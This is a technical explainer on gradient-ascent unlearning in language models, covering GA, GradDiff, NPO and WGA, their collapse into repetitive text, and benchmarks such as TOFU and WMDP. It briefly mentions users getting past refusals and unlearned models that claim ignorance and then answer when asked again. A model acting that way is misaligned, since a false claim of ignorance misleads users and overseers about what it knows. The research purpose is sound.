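# How gradient-ascent unlearning fails: collapsed text, fabricated answers and facts left behind

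## What gradient-ascent unlearning is and what a good result would look like

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. In a large language model, the target is usually a set of facts or passages, such as a private person's address or the text of a novel. Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method, and many others build on it. Developers take the questions and answers that the model should forget, called the forget set, and run ordinary training on them in reverse. This makes each known answer less likely but doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

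Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals ask for their personal data to be erased, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes it as one of several laws that create a need for unlearning. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and a lawsuit followed, according to *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022). Copyright holders have also sued, including the New York Times, which took OpenAI and Microsoft to court over the use of its articles in training. How far the law will go remains unclear. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court overturned the decision, according to *Machine Unlearning for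 Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

Hazardous knowledge, for instance about pathogens or cyberattacks, raises a different problem. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is safer, because it has no such information to give even when a user gets past its refusals.

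The clean solution would be to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Jang and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3.5 million times as much computation as unlearning, for a model that is small by current standards. The same fact can also appear in many documents, and developers have no reliable way to find all of them in a training corpus drawn from the web.

### The loss and its reversal

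A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the part of the answer already written. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

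Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model gives the whole answer a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$.

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that number, $\ell=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. It comes to about 1.0 in the example, and would be 6.9 if the answer's probability fell to one in a thousand. Ordinary training works out which small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, then moves the weights the opposite way. This is gradient descent. Gradient ascent takes the step in the direction that raises the loss. Over a forget set $D_F$, its objective is to minimise the average log-probability of the answers:

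$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that because training on all the data lowered the loss on the forget set, raising that loss again should approximately revert this part of the training and leave something close to a model that learned only from the rest. The reversal is only approximate because ascent starts from the finished weights, whereas the model learned each fact at some earlier point, and later training has moved the same weights for other reasons. Ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm in the loss can fall without limit, and a run that goes on too long can make the model's text collapse into repetition.

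Most practical versions therefore add a second term that uses a retain set $D_R$, data the model should go on handling as before. Writing $L(D)$ for the average prediction loss on a dataset, gradient difference (GradDiff) is

$$\min_\theta\ -L(D_F)+\lambda\,L(D_R)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, weight the two equally and draw one retained example for every forgotten one, so that the cost grows only with the size of the forget set. The KL-regularised form replaces the ordinary training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\theta_0$:

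$$\min_\theta\ -L(D_F)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. GradDiff's retain term rewards the right answer to a retained question, while the KL term rewards giving every possible next token the probability it had before unlearning, whether or not that token is correct. Both terms apply only to retained questions, so the objective on the questions to be forgotten is still plain gradient ascent.

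### From classifiers to language models

Researchers first used gradient ascent to make classifiers forget. Jang and colleagues then applied it to specific token sequences in language models. An image classifier that loses the label "cat" can still choose from a few dozen other labels, while a language model, as they observe, chooses among some 50,000 tokens at every step. They tried to remove 200-token passages that the GPT-Neo models were known to reproduce, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model recalled it no better than text it had never seen.

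The early results looked good, at least for larger models. After the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, unlearned 32 passages at once, a measure of how much text an attacker could extract fell from 70.4% to 1.6%. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks slipped only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, was damaged far more, and its score on dialogue tasks dropped from 9.4 to 2.6. Unlearning 128 passages together substantially degraded models of every size, but unlearning them in four successive batches of 32 caused almost no damage.

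Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) extended unlearning from passages to kinds of behaviour, including harmful replies and false claims, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They chose gradient ascent mainly because it needs only examples of what the model should not say, which are easy to collect from user reports. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard alternative, also needs examples of good answers, which people often have to write. They also noted that gradient ascent takes little computation, and supposed that a large model has enough capacity to absorb a crude update. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, harmful replies to the prompts used in unlearning fell from 54% to 2%.

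After unlearning, the models mostly produced whitespace or nonsense in place of the harmful replies. Yao and colleagues accepted this, arguing that a method with no examples of good answers cannot be expected to produce any, and that no answer is better than a false one.

### What the model can say instead

The table shows the range of outcomes for one question from the TOFU dataset, which asks what the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, do for a living. According to the dataset, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The false substitute in the table paraphrases a real output from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), and the other rows are illustrations.

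| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| The fact itself | The father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. |
| Part of the fact | The father works as an engineer. |
| A false substitute | The father is a makeup artist and the mother is a research scientist. |
| An admission of ignorance | I don't know. |
| Meaningless text | The father work work work work |

A model can fit more than one row. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes models that first claim not to know something, then give an answer when the user asks again.

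Which of these responses is a success depends on the standard. The older standard is the retrained model, which is trained without the forget set. Ren and colleagues define the task as finding the output distribution closest to that of the retrained model. Xu and colleagues note that exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones, which is stricter than requiring the models to agree on a list of prompts. By this standard, whether a response in the table is right depends on whether a model trained without the forget set would have answered the same way.

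Such models make up answers. The makeup artist in the table came from a model that Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors except the forgotten tenth. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, 74% of that model's answers on the forget set counted as hallucinations, so an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would fabricate answers to about three quarters of those questions.

The other standard is whether the response is useful and honest to the person reading it. Gu and colleagues require the model to keep its abilities and its honesty on retained knowledge, and to admit consistently that it doesn't know the forgotten facts, even when questions are rephrased or repeated. They count a fabricated substitute as a failure and consider it more misleading than open uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues add that readers may believe the false version and spread it, and the person who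 asked to be forgotten may then have to reveal the truth to correct it.

There is still a case for the retrained model. A refusal does not establish removal, because a model can say "I don't know" while the knowledge is still intact. A refusal can also reveal that the data was once there. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) require that nobody be able to detect that the forget set was ever in the training data, and they treat an abnormally high loss on it as a leak, just as they do an abnormally low one. A model that refuses to answer questions about one particular person could reveal past training on that person's data in the same way.

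A more recent objection is that gradient ascent may have no single retrained model to match. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearned one of the datasets. The models diverged, and their loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20% between orderings. For linear regression, they proved that each ascent step multiplies the existing difference between two models in the directions spanned by the forget set, so the models' predictions diverge exponentially and at most one model can stay near the retrained one. The result applies only to methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it doesn't cover GradDiff or the KL form.

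Comparison with a retrained model is sometimes impossible, because a request to remove knowledge of a subject may not correspond to any identifiable set of training records. In that case, nobody can say what data the retrained model should have been trained on.

### The test beds

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the facts exist nowhere else, retraining a model without the forgotten authors takes little compute, and the retrained model used for comparison can't have learned those facts from another source. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto test bed.

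*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 real, famous people whom the model can already answer questions about. It supplies only the target's name, with no forget or retain texts, so the original model has to generate the material for its own unlearning. The 13,131 test items on the targets include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts, and another 11,379 cover neighbouring facts that the model should retain.

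WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. The aim is to lower accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing while maintaining general ability. The results are not compared with a retrained model.

MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, scores unlearning on six properties, using large collections of real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Data owners want no verbatim copying of their text, no remaining knowledge of its content and no trace of its use in training. The companies running the model want to preserve its other abilities, even when removal requests are large or keep arriving.

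### The scores

ROUGE measures the word overlap between a model's output and a reference answer. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and the model gives the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". Eight of the reference's ten words match, so the score is 0.8 even though the answer is false. A low score does not necessarily mean that unlearning succeeded either, since the retrained model of Yuan and colleagues, which had never seen the forgotten answers, averaged 0.41 on them.

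The truth ratio looks at probabilities instead of the text produced. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the correct answer and five similar but false answers $\hat y_i$, and compute

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p(\hat y_i\mid x)^{1/|\hat y_i|}}{p(\tilde y\mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

The exponents correct for answer length. A model that has learned the fact assigns the paraphrase a higher probability than the false answers, which gives a ratio well below 1, while a model that has learned nothing relevant should assign true and false answers about the same probability.

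Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. A single very low score sharply lowers a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. Maini and colleagues collect the truth ratios of both models on the forget set and compare them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test detects no difference between the models, and values below 0.05 are conventionally treated as a significant difference. Before any unlearning, a model fine-tuned on every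 author scores about $2\times10^{-19}$ on the 10% split. None of the four methods in the original experiments, including GA and GradDiff, scored above 0.05 on the 1% split, and on the larger splits the models that reached high forget quality were no longer usable.

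## Why gradient ascent turns answers into repeated or meaningless text

Gradient ascent makes larger updates as a model loses an answer, whereas ordinary training makes smaller ones as the model learns it. The updates stay at full strength long after the answer has disappeared. The text usually becomes repetitive or meaningless during this later stage, when further steps no longer remove anything a reader would recognise as the fact.

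### A loss with no floor

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ordinary training raises the logit $z_y$ of the correct next token $y$ by an amount proportional to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the probability is already 0.99, the increase is a hundredth of the maximum. The loss, $-\log p_y$, can't fall below zero, so training can barely reduce it further once the model predicts its training data well.

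Gradient ascent (GA) keeps the factor $1-p_y$ but reverses the direction of the update. The update is now weak at the start and grows towards its maximum strength as the token's probability, $p_y$, approaches zero. GA minimises $\log p_y$, which can fall without limit.

| Probability of the known token | Value that GA minimises | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
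| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 |
| $10^{-6}$ | −13.8 | almost 1 |
| $10^{-20}$ | −46.1 | almost 1 |

When the token's probability is 0.01, the model would choose it about once in a hundred attempts, and most users would call the fact forgotten. Lowering the probability further to $10^{-20}$ makes no visible difference to the answer, but it improves the objective nine times as much as the drop from 1 to 0.01.

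Zhang and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier with a softmax output. Once the classifier has stopped predicting a forgotten label, the gradient on that label's weights is approximately the input vector itself, and its size no longer depends on how thoroughly the classifier has forgotten the label. Each step moves the output by a constant amount, so the model may pass close to the retrained model but doesn't stay there. They think some divergence is probably unavoidable, because unlearning has to undo earlier optimisation, but they object to how fast gradient ascent diverges.

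It is less well understood why runaway scores lead to repeated words. One likely reason is that most of a forgotten answer is ordinary language. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words state the fact, but GA lowers the probability of all ten. The model uses the same weights to produce words such as "the" and "of" in nearly everything it writes, so making them less likely here can make them less likely elsewhere. The lost probability moves to other tokens. If one of them becomes the top choice in many contexts, the model writes it repeatedly, and each repetition becomes part of the text that it continues.

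One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this account. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved forget quality, though they had expected it to help only the retained answers. They conjecture that the retain data preserve sentence patterns while the unlearning term removes the particular facts, so the model's answers are fluent but contain the wrong names, much like a retrained model's.

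### Most force on the tokens already forgotten

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the damage to one factor in the gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The factor $1/p$ is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1,000 for a token with probability 0.001. Researchers who ran gradient ascent on the 5% split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B found that this factor passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30 of about 60. They call it the inverse confidence and hold it mainly responsible for excessive unlearning, since it concentrates training on tokens that the model has already forgotten.

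The steps did not grow by that factor of $10^{17}$, because the other factor, $\nabla_\theta p$, shrinks along with $p$. In a softmax, a token's probability changes with its own score at the rate $p(1-p)$, and multiplying by $1/p$ gives the $1-p$ in the table above. Wang and colleagues also capped the length of the whole gradient at 1. The factor $1/p$ cancels the shrinkage that would otherwise bring the process to a stop. It also skews each update toward tokens that are already improbable. A token that still has probability 0.99 gets about a hundredth of the push that goes to one with probability near 0.

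Researchers tracked the damage at each step by taking the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the prediction loss on some test data. A negative value means that the next step will make predictions on those data worse. On the forget set, where this is the aim, the value fell from about zero to −350,000, most steeply between steps 20 and 40. On the retained data, it followed the same course at a similar scale. Before step 20, however, the effect on the forget set could exceed the damage elsewhere.

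Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of its current probability:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\Big[\sum_t p_t^{\,\alpha}\log p_t\Big]$$

If the weight $p_t^{\,\alpha}$ is held constant within each step, the push on a token's score becomes $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the token's probability does. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain GA, and $\alpha=1$ cancels the inverse probability exactly. The TOFU experiments on the 5% split used $\alpha=5$, so a token at probability 0.5 kept about 3% of its GA weight and a token at 0.1 kept only 0.001%. Wang and colleagues say that WGA works as a form of early stopping, which in effect happens separately for each token.

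On that split, with a KL retain term added to every method, GA reduced Llama-2-7B's model utility from 0.63 to zero, while WGA left it at 0.64. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the best-known alternative, reduced it to 0.53. NPO scored higher than WGA on forget quality, but both stayed far below the 0.05 threshold. If $\alpha$ is high, the unlearning updates can shrink before the model has forgotten enough.

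### The NPO loss and its fading weight

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one and drops the preferred half of the pair. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to the whole answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

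$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta>0$ controls how soon the push weakens. Differentiating gives the GA gradient for each answer, multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}$$

At the start, $r=1$ and $W=1$, so NPO's first step is the same as GA's. Suppose training then makes each token of a 20-token answer ten times less likely. The whole answer is now $10^{20}$ times less likely, so $r=10^{-20}$. With $\beta=0.1$, $r^{\beta}$ is 0.01 and $W$ is about 0.02. GA's weight is still 1, so GA pushes this answer down about fifty times as hard as NPO does.

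The weight depends strongly on $\beta$ and also on the answer's length. With $\beta=0.5$, the same answer would have a weight of about $2\times10^{-10}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into GA as $\beta$ approaches zero. A five-token answer with the same tenfold drop per token has $r=10^{-5}$ and a weight of 0.48, so training keeps lowering the probability of short answers for longer.

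Because the ratio $r$ is computed over the whole answer, a collapse in the probability of one or two tokens can stop training from lowering the probability of the others. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version that computes the ratio and the weight separately for each token. On the 5% split, model utility ended at 0.63, compared with 0.53 for ordinary NPO.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

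How much does the fading weight help? Zhang and colleagues answer this with a theorem about logistic regression, in which a model with weights $\theta$ predicts a yes-or-no label from an input vector $x$ with probability $\text{sigmoid}(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$. They run gradient descent on the GA or NPO loss for $t$ steps of size $\eta$, using $n_f$ forgotten examples whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. The theorem measures distance from the starting weights in the norm $\|v\|_{X^\top X}=\|Xv\|$, which is the total change in the model's scores on the forgotten examples. Up to constants that don't depend on $t$,

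$$\text{GA:}\ \ \|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X}\ \sim\ \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n_f}}\qquad\quad \text{NPO:}\ \ \|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\|_{X^\top X}\ \sim\ \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{c\,\eta t}{n_f}+1\Big)$$

In words, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA and with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $s$ be how far an answer's score has fallen after time $t$. GA lowers the score at a constant rate, taken here as 1, so $s=t$. If the rate instead decays as $e^{-\beta s}$, then $s=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta t)$. With $\beta=0.1$, after 1,000 units of time the score has fallen by 1,000 under GA and by 46 under the decaying rate. After 10,000 units, it has fallen by 10,000 under GA and by 69 under the decaying rate.

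The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There are no more forgotten examples than input dimensions, and $XX^\top$ is invertible.
- The starting weights have bounded length, and the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive bounds.
- The inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by $n_f$.
- For NPO, the step size is at most 1.

The third assumption, that an update on one example hardly affects the others, fits language models badly because 20 questions about one author share a name, a vocabulary and a sentence pattern. The theorem also covers only the scores on forgotten examples, so it doesn't directly predict fluency. And it assumes plain gradient descent, while the TOFU experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is insensitive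 to the overall scale of a loss. If the weight $W$ falls equally on all answers, the actual steps may therefore shrink by less than $W$ suggests.

### What the experiments found

The language-model runs from 2024 match the theory. Zhang and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs (passes through the data). On the 1% split, where they tested the model after every gradient step, forget quality under both GA and GradDiff peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. On the 5% and 10% splits, it peaked below 0.05, then dropped to a tiny value. Under GA alone, model utility also quickly fell to zero. The NPO variants reached a plateau after several epochs and stayed there.

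The evidence of collapse in these experiments was the two TOFU scores, the KL divergence from the original model, and samples of gibberish. There was no count of garbled answers.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) unlearned 400 TOFU questions (the 10% split) from Llama-2-7B and reported what share of the model's answers to those questions was gibberish.

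| Method | How it works | Epochs | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Raises the loss on the forget set | 1 | 100% |
| SCRUB | Moves outputs away from the original model on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set | 3 | 45.25% |
| NPO | Uses GA with a fading weight | 3 | 23.58% |
| SCRN | Takes a few steps that use the curvature of the loss | – | 10.75% |
| DareU | Uses reinforcement learning to make answers less traceable to the forgotten data | 1 | 4.08% |
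| GradDiff | Combines GA with training on retained data | 1 | 0% |
| IDK | Trains the model to answer "I don't know" | 1 | 0% |

The paper that proposes DareU shows typical outputs, such as severely repeated tokens under GA, fragments of words and punctuation under SCRUB, and whole sentences that recur under NPO. It gives no rule for deciding which answers count as gibberish, so borderline cases are hard to judge. The percentages are consistent with a total of 1,200 answers from three runs, but the reported spread between runs is zero for every method, even where other scores varied widely. Still, GA clearly ruined every answer after a single epoch.

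The zero for GradDiff suggests that the retain term helps, but it comes from one epoch and one setting. Lu and colleagues ran a harder test in which the retain set included 400 paraphrases of forgotten examples. GradDiff's ROUGE score fell from 0.42 in the main experiment to 0.003 on the forget set, and from 0.60 to 0.10 on the retain set. Since even a retrained model scores about 0.4 on the forget set, a score near zero suggests that the model no longer wrote relevant sentences.

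A step-by-step audit shows how suddenly GA can fail. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive planted phrase. After unlearning, they gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and recorded how often its answer contained the whole phrase word for word.

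| Unlearning steps | GA | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | about 0.87–0.88 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 1,600 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

From 400 steps on, GA also scored zero on the other 300 probes, which were ordinary questions about the same authors. The two methods were indistinguishable at 100 steps, as expected with a weight that starts at 1.

Li, Fan and Zhuang interpret the zeros as collapse, but their test checks only for exact wording and doesn't score fluency, so a polite refusal or a close paraphrase would also count as zero. The phrases vanished from the model's written reasoning at the same time, which is better evidence of a general breakdown. Under NPO, the reasoning still contained 83% of them after 1,600 steps.

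### Stopping in time

Developers who use GA often stop training during the useful stage before collapse, but that stage is short and its timing varies. It ended after six steps in one TOFU setting and after roughly 20 in another. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that utility collapsed within tens of steps. Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in the best stopping time.

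Forget quality would show when to stop, but computing it requires a retrained model, and a developer who had one wouldn't need to unlearn. In practice, the stopping rule has to use a measure that takes less compute. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes a method that tests the model after each round and stops once a measure such as verbatim memorisation drops below a threshold. The method starts with a small set of layers and adds another only if the model fails the test, which makes an aggressive first update less likely.

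A test for when to stop unlearning may give little warning of damage, as work on speech recognition shows. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) stopped unlearning when the model got 75% of the words wrong on the recordings it should forget. The error rate typically stayed fairly stable for the first epochs and then jumped, often from below 60% to above 80% within one epoch. The paper takes this as evidence that the exact threshold hardly matters. The jump also means that a developer who checks once per epoch could find the model almost unchanged at one check and badly damaged at the next.

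Tests of this kind use only the forgotten data, so a model that repeats one word endlessly will pass them. A usable stopping rule also needs a check on fluency or on retained answers. Even with that check, a single stopping point can't suit every question. Lu and colleagues found that a retrained model's log-probabilities for the forgotten answers vary widely, because the remaining data make some of those answers easier to guess than others. Training that lowers all the log-probabilities together will lower some too far and others not far enough.

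Some newer losses have a built-in stopping point. *BLADE* (2026) raises the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy of its predictions, until the entropy reaches a set fraction $\tau$ of its maximum, $\log V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The gradient is exactly zero above that level. With 50,000 tokens and $\tau=0.5$, for example, the loss would stop raising the entropy once it matched that of an even choice among about 224 tokens.

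### Whether NPO prevents collapse or delays it

NPO has no such cut-off. Its loss has a lower bound, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits for its stability, but that doesn't keep the weights bounded. The loss approaches its minimum of zero only as $r$ approaches zero, which requires the scores to keep falling indefinitely. Under the theorem, NPO therefore diverges more slowly than gradient ascent but never stops. A larger step size or a smaller $\beta$ makes it diverge sooner.

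Experiments also show that NPO's stability depends on the set-up. NPO was stable for ten epochs in the original TOFU runs, but in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, almost a quarter of the model's answers were gibberish after three epochs. The original runs updated the model with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Lu and colleagues used $1.5\times10^{-4}$ and trained small added matrices known as LoRA adapters, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Gu and colleagues also found repeated tokens after NPO, in answers about the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx.

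Unlearning can also make answers stop early. In the audit by Li, Fan and Zhuang, a planted phrase appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 14 cases after 1,600 steps of NPO. In 12 of them, the answer repeated the opening words from the prompt and stopped. On a second model, based on Llama with 8 billion parameters, the same number of steps removed none of the planted phrases.

That last result reflects a difficulty with any loss whose push against the correct answer fades. Yin and colleagues compared the probability of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. Across 14 unlearning methods and three model sizes, the correct token was stronger relative to its competitor than in the retrained model in 41 of 42 cases. They argue that, for losses like NPO, the retain term keeps the correct answer probable once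 the push against it has weakened. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, which fell below the retrained level only by losing its general abilities.

One proposal adds a loss whose strength depends on the remaining distance to the retrained model, so it stays strong while the answer is still too likely and weakens afterwards. This brought the correct token's probability below its value in the retrained model in 66 of 70 cases, but often far below it, and the main drawback was lower performance on retained data.

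## Where the probability taken from a forgotten answer goes

At each position in an answer, a language model's probabilities for all possible next tokens add up to one. If gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.10, the other tokens must gain a total of 0.80. The GA loss doesn't specify how that gain is split among them, so the split depends on the softmax and on the probabilities the model already assigned.

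### One update, step by step

Suppose that training could change each token's logit directly. GA minimises $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct next token. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to that token's own logit and $-p_k$ with respect to the logit of any other token $k$. A step of size $s$ against these derivatives gives

$$\Delta z_y=-s\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_k=+s\,p_k\quad (k\neq y)$$

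Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit and raises the other tokens' logits by the same total amount, with each increase proportional to that token's current probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, traces this to the softmax denominator, $\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising the other logits enlarges the denominator, which also makes the correct token less likely, and raising the highest of them by a given amount enlarges it the most.

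One TOFU question asks which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, and the correct answer is English. Suppose the model gives English a probability of 0.90, Mandarin 0.06 and French 0.03. To keep the arithmetic short, let a single token stand for everything else, at 0.01. One step with $s=5$ has this effect:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | Multiplier $e^{\Delta z}$ | After |
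|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Mandarin | 0.06 | +0.30 | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.03 | +0.15 | 1.16 | 0.05 |
| Other | 0.01 | +0.05 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives four numbers that add up to 0.67, and dividing them by 0.67 makes them add up to one again. Mandarin doubles, while French gains 73% and the last token 56%. Further steps of the same size widen the gap:

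| Steps taken | English | Mandarin | French | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.000002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

French gains probability for two steps and then falls almost to zero, although its logit rises at every step. Each step divides by the average multiplier, weighted by probability, so a token gains only if its own multiplier is above that average. In the first step the average is 0.67, and every alternative gains. In the fourth it is about 76, because Mandarin now dominates the average, while French has a multiplier of only 1.5. Mandarin never loses probability because the most likely alternative always has the largest multiplier.

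Removing English and rescaling the other probabilities would give Mandarin 0.60, French 0.30 and the last token 0.10. GA instead increases Mandarin's lead over French from two to one to about 640 to one. Any lead one alternative has over another, however small, grows with each step, unless the two start exactly equal, in which case they stay equal.

The fading weight in negative preference optimization (NPO) works like a shrinking $s$. If the push had faded almost to nothing after the second step here, English would have been left at 0.51 and Mandarin at 0.35. If it had faded after the third step instead, Mandarin would have been at 0.89. NPO can therefore leave the alternatives well above their original probability.

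### The squeezing effect

Training a real model changes weights that all tokens and prompts share, so it can't adjust logits one by one, and the example captures only the core of what happens. Ren's thesis moves one step closer to a real model by training the last layer, which multiplies a fixed feature vector $h$ for each prompt by a matrix of weights. For the prompt in training, the update is exactly the one above, with $s$ equal to the learning rate times the squared length of $h$. For another prompt with features $h'$, the logits shift in the same pattern, scaled by the learning rate times $h\cdot h'$. A question with similar features gets nearly the same shift, and one with features at right angles to $h$ gets none.

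Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, generalise this to a network in which all the weights can change. They ask how one training step on a prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$ alters the model's predictions for some other prompt $x_o$, and split the change into three factors:

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u,y_u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the factors act from right to left:

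- $G$ is the loss term, which gives the direction and strength of the push on each logit for $x_u$. Ordinary training and GA have the same $G$ with opposite signs.
- $K$ is the similarity term. It measures how far a weight change that moves the logits for $x_u$ also moves those for $x_o$.
- $A$ is the softmax term, which subtracts the average change in the logits so that the probabilities still add up to one.

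The formula leaves out effects of order $\eta^2$. To apply it over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. In their demonstration with handwritten digits, a network that learns to answer "4" for one image also becomes more likely to answer "4" for similar-looking digits, such as a 9.

They call this lopsided redistribution the squeezing effect. For logistic regression, they prove that training against one label lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. Among the remaining labels, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already sharply peaked and when the suppressed label was unlikely to begin with. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*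 (2026) uses the same simplified model and reports that several of its patterns also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

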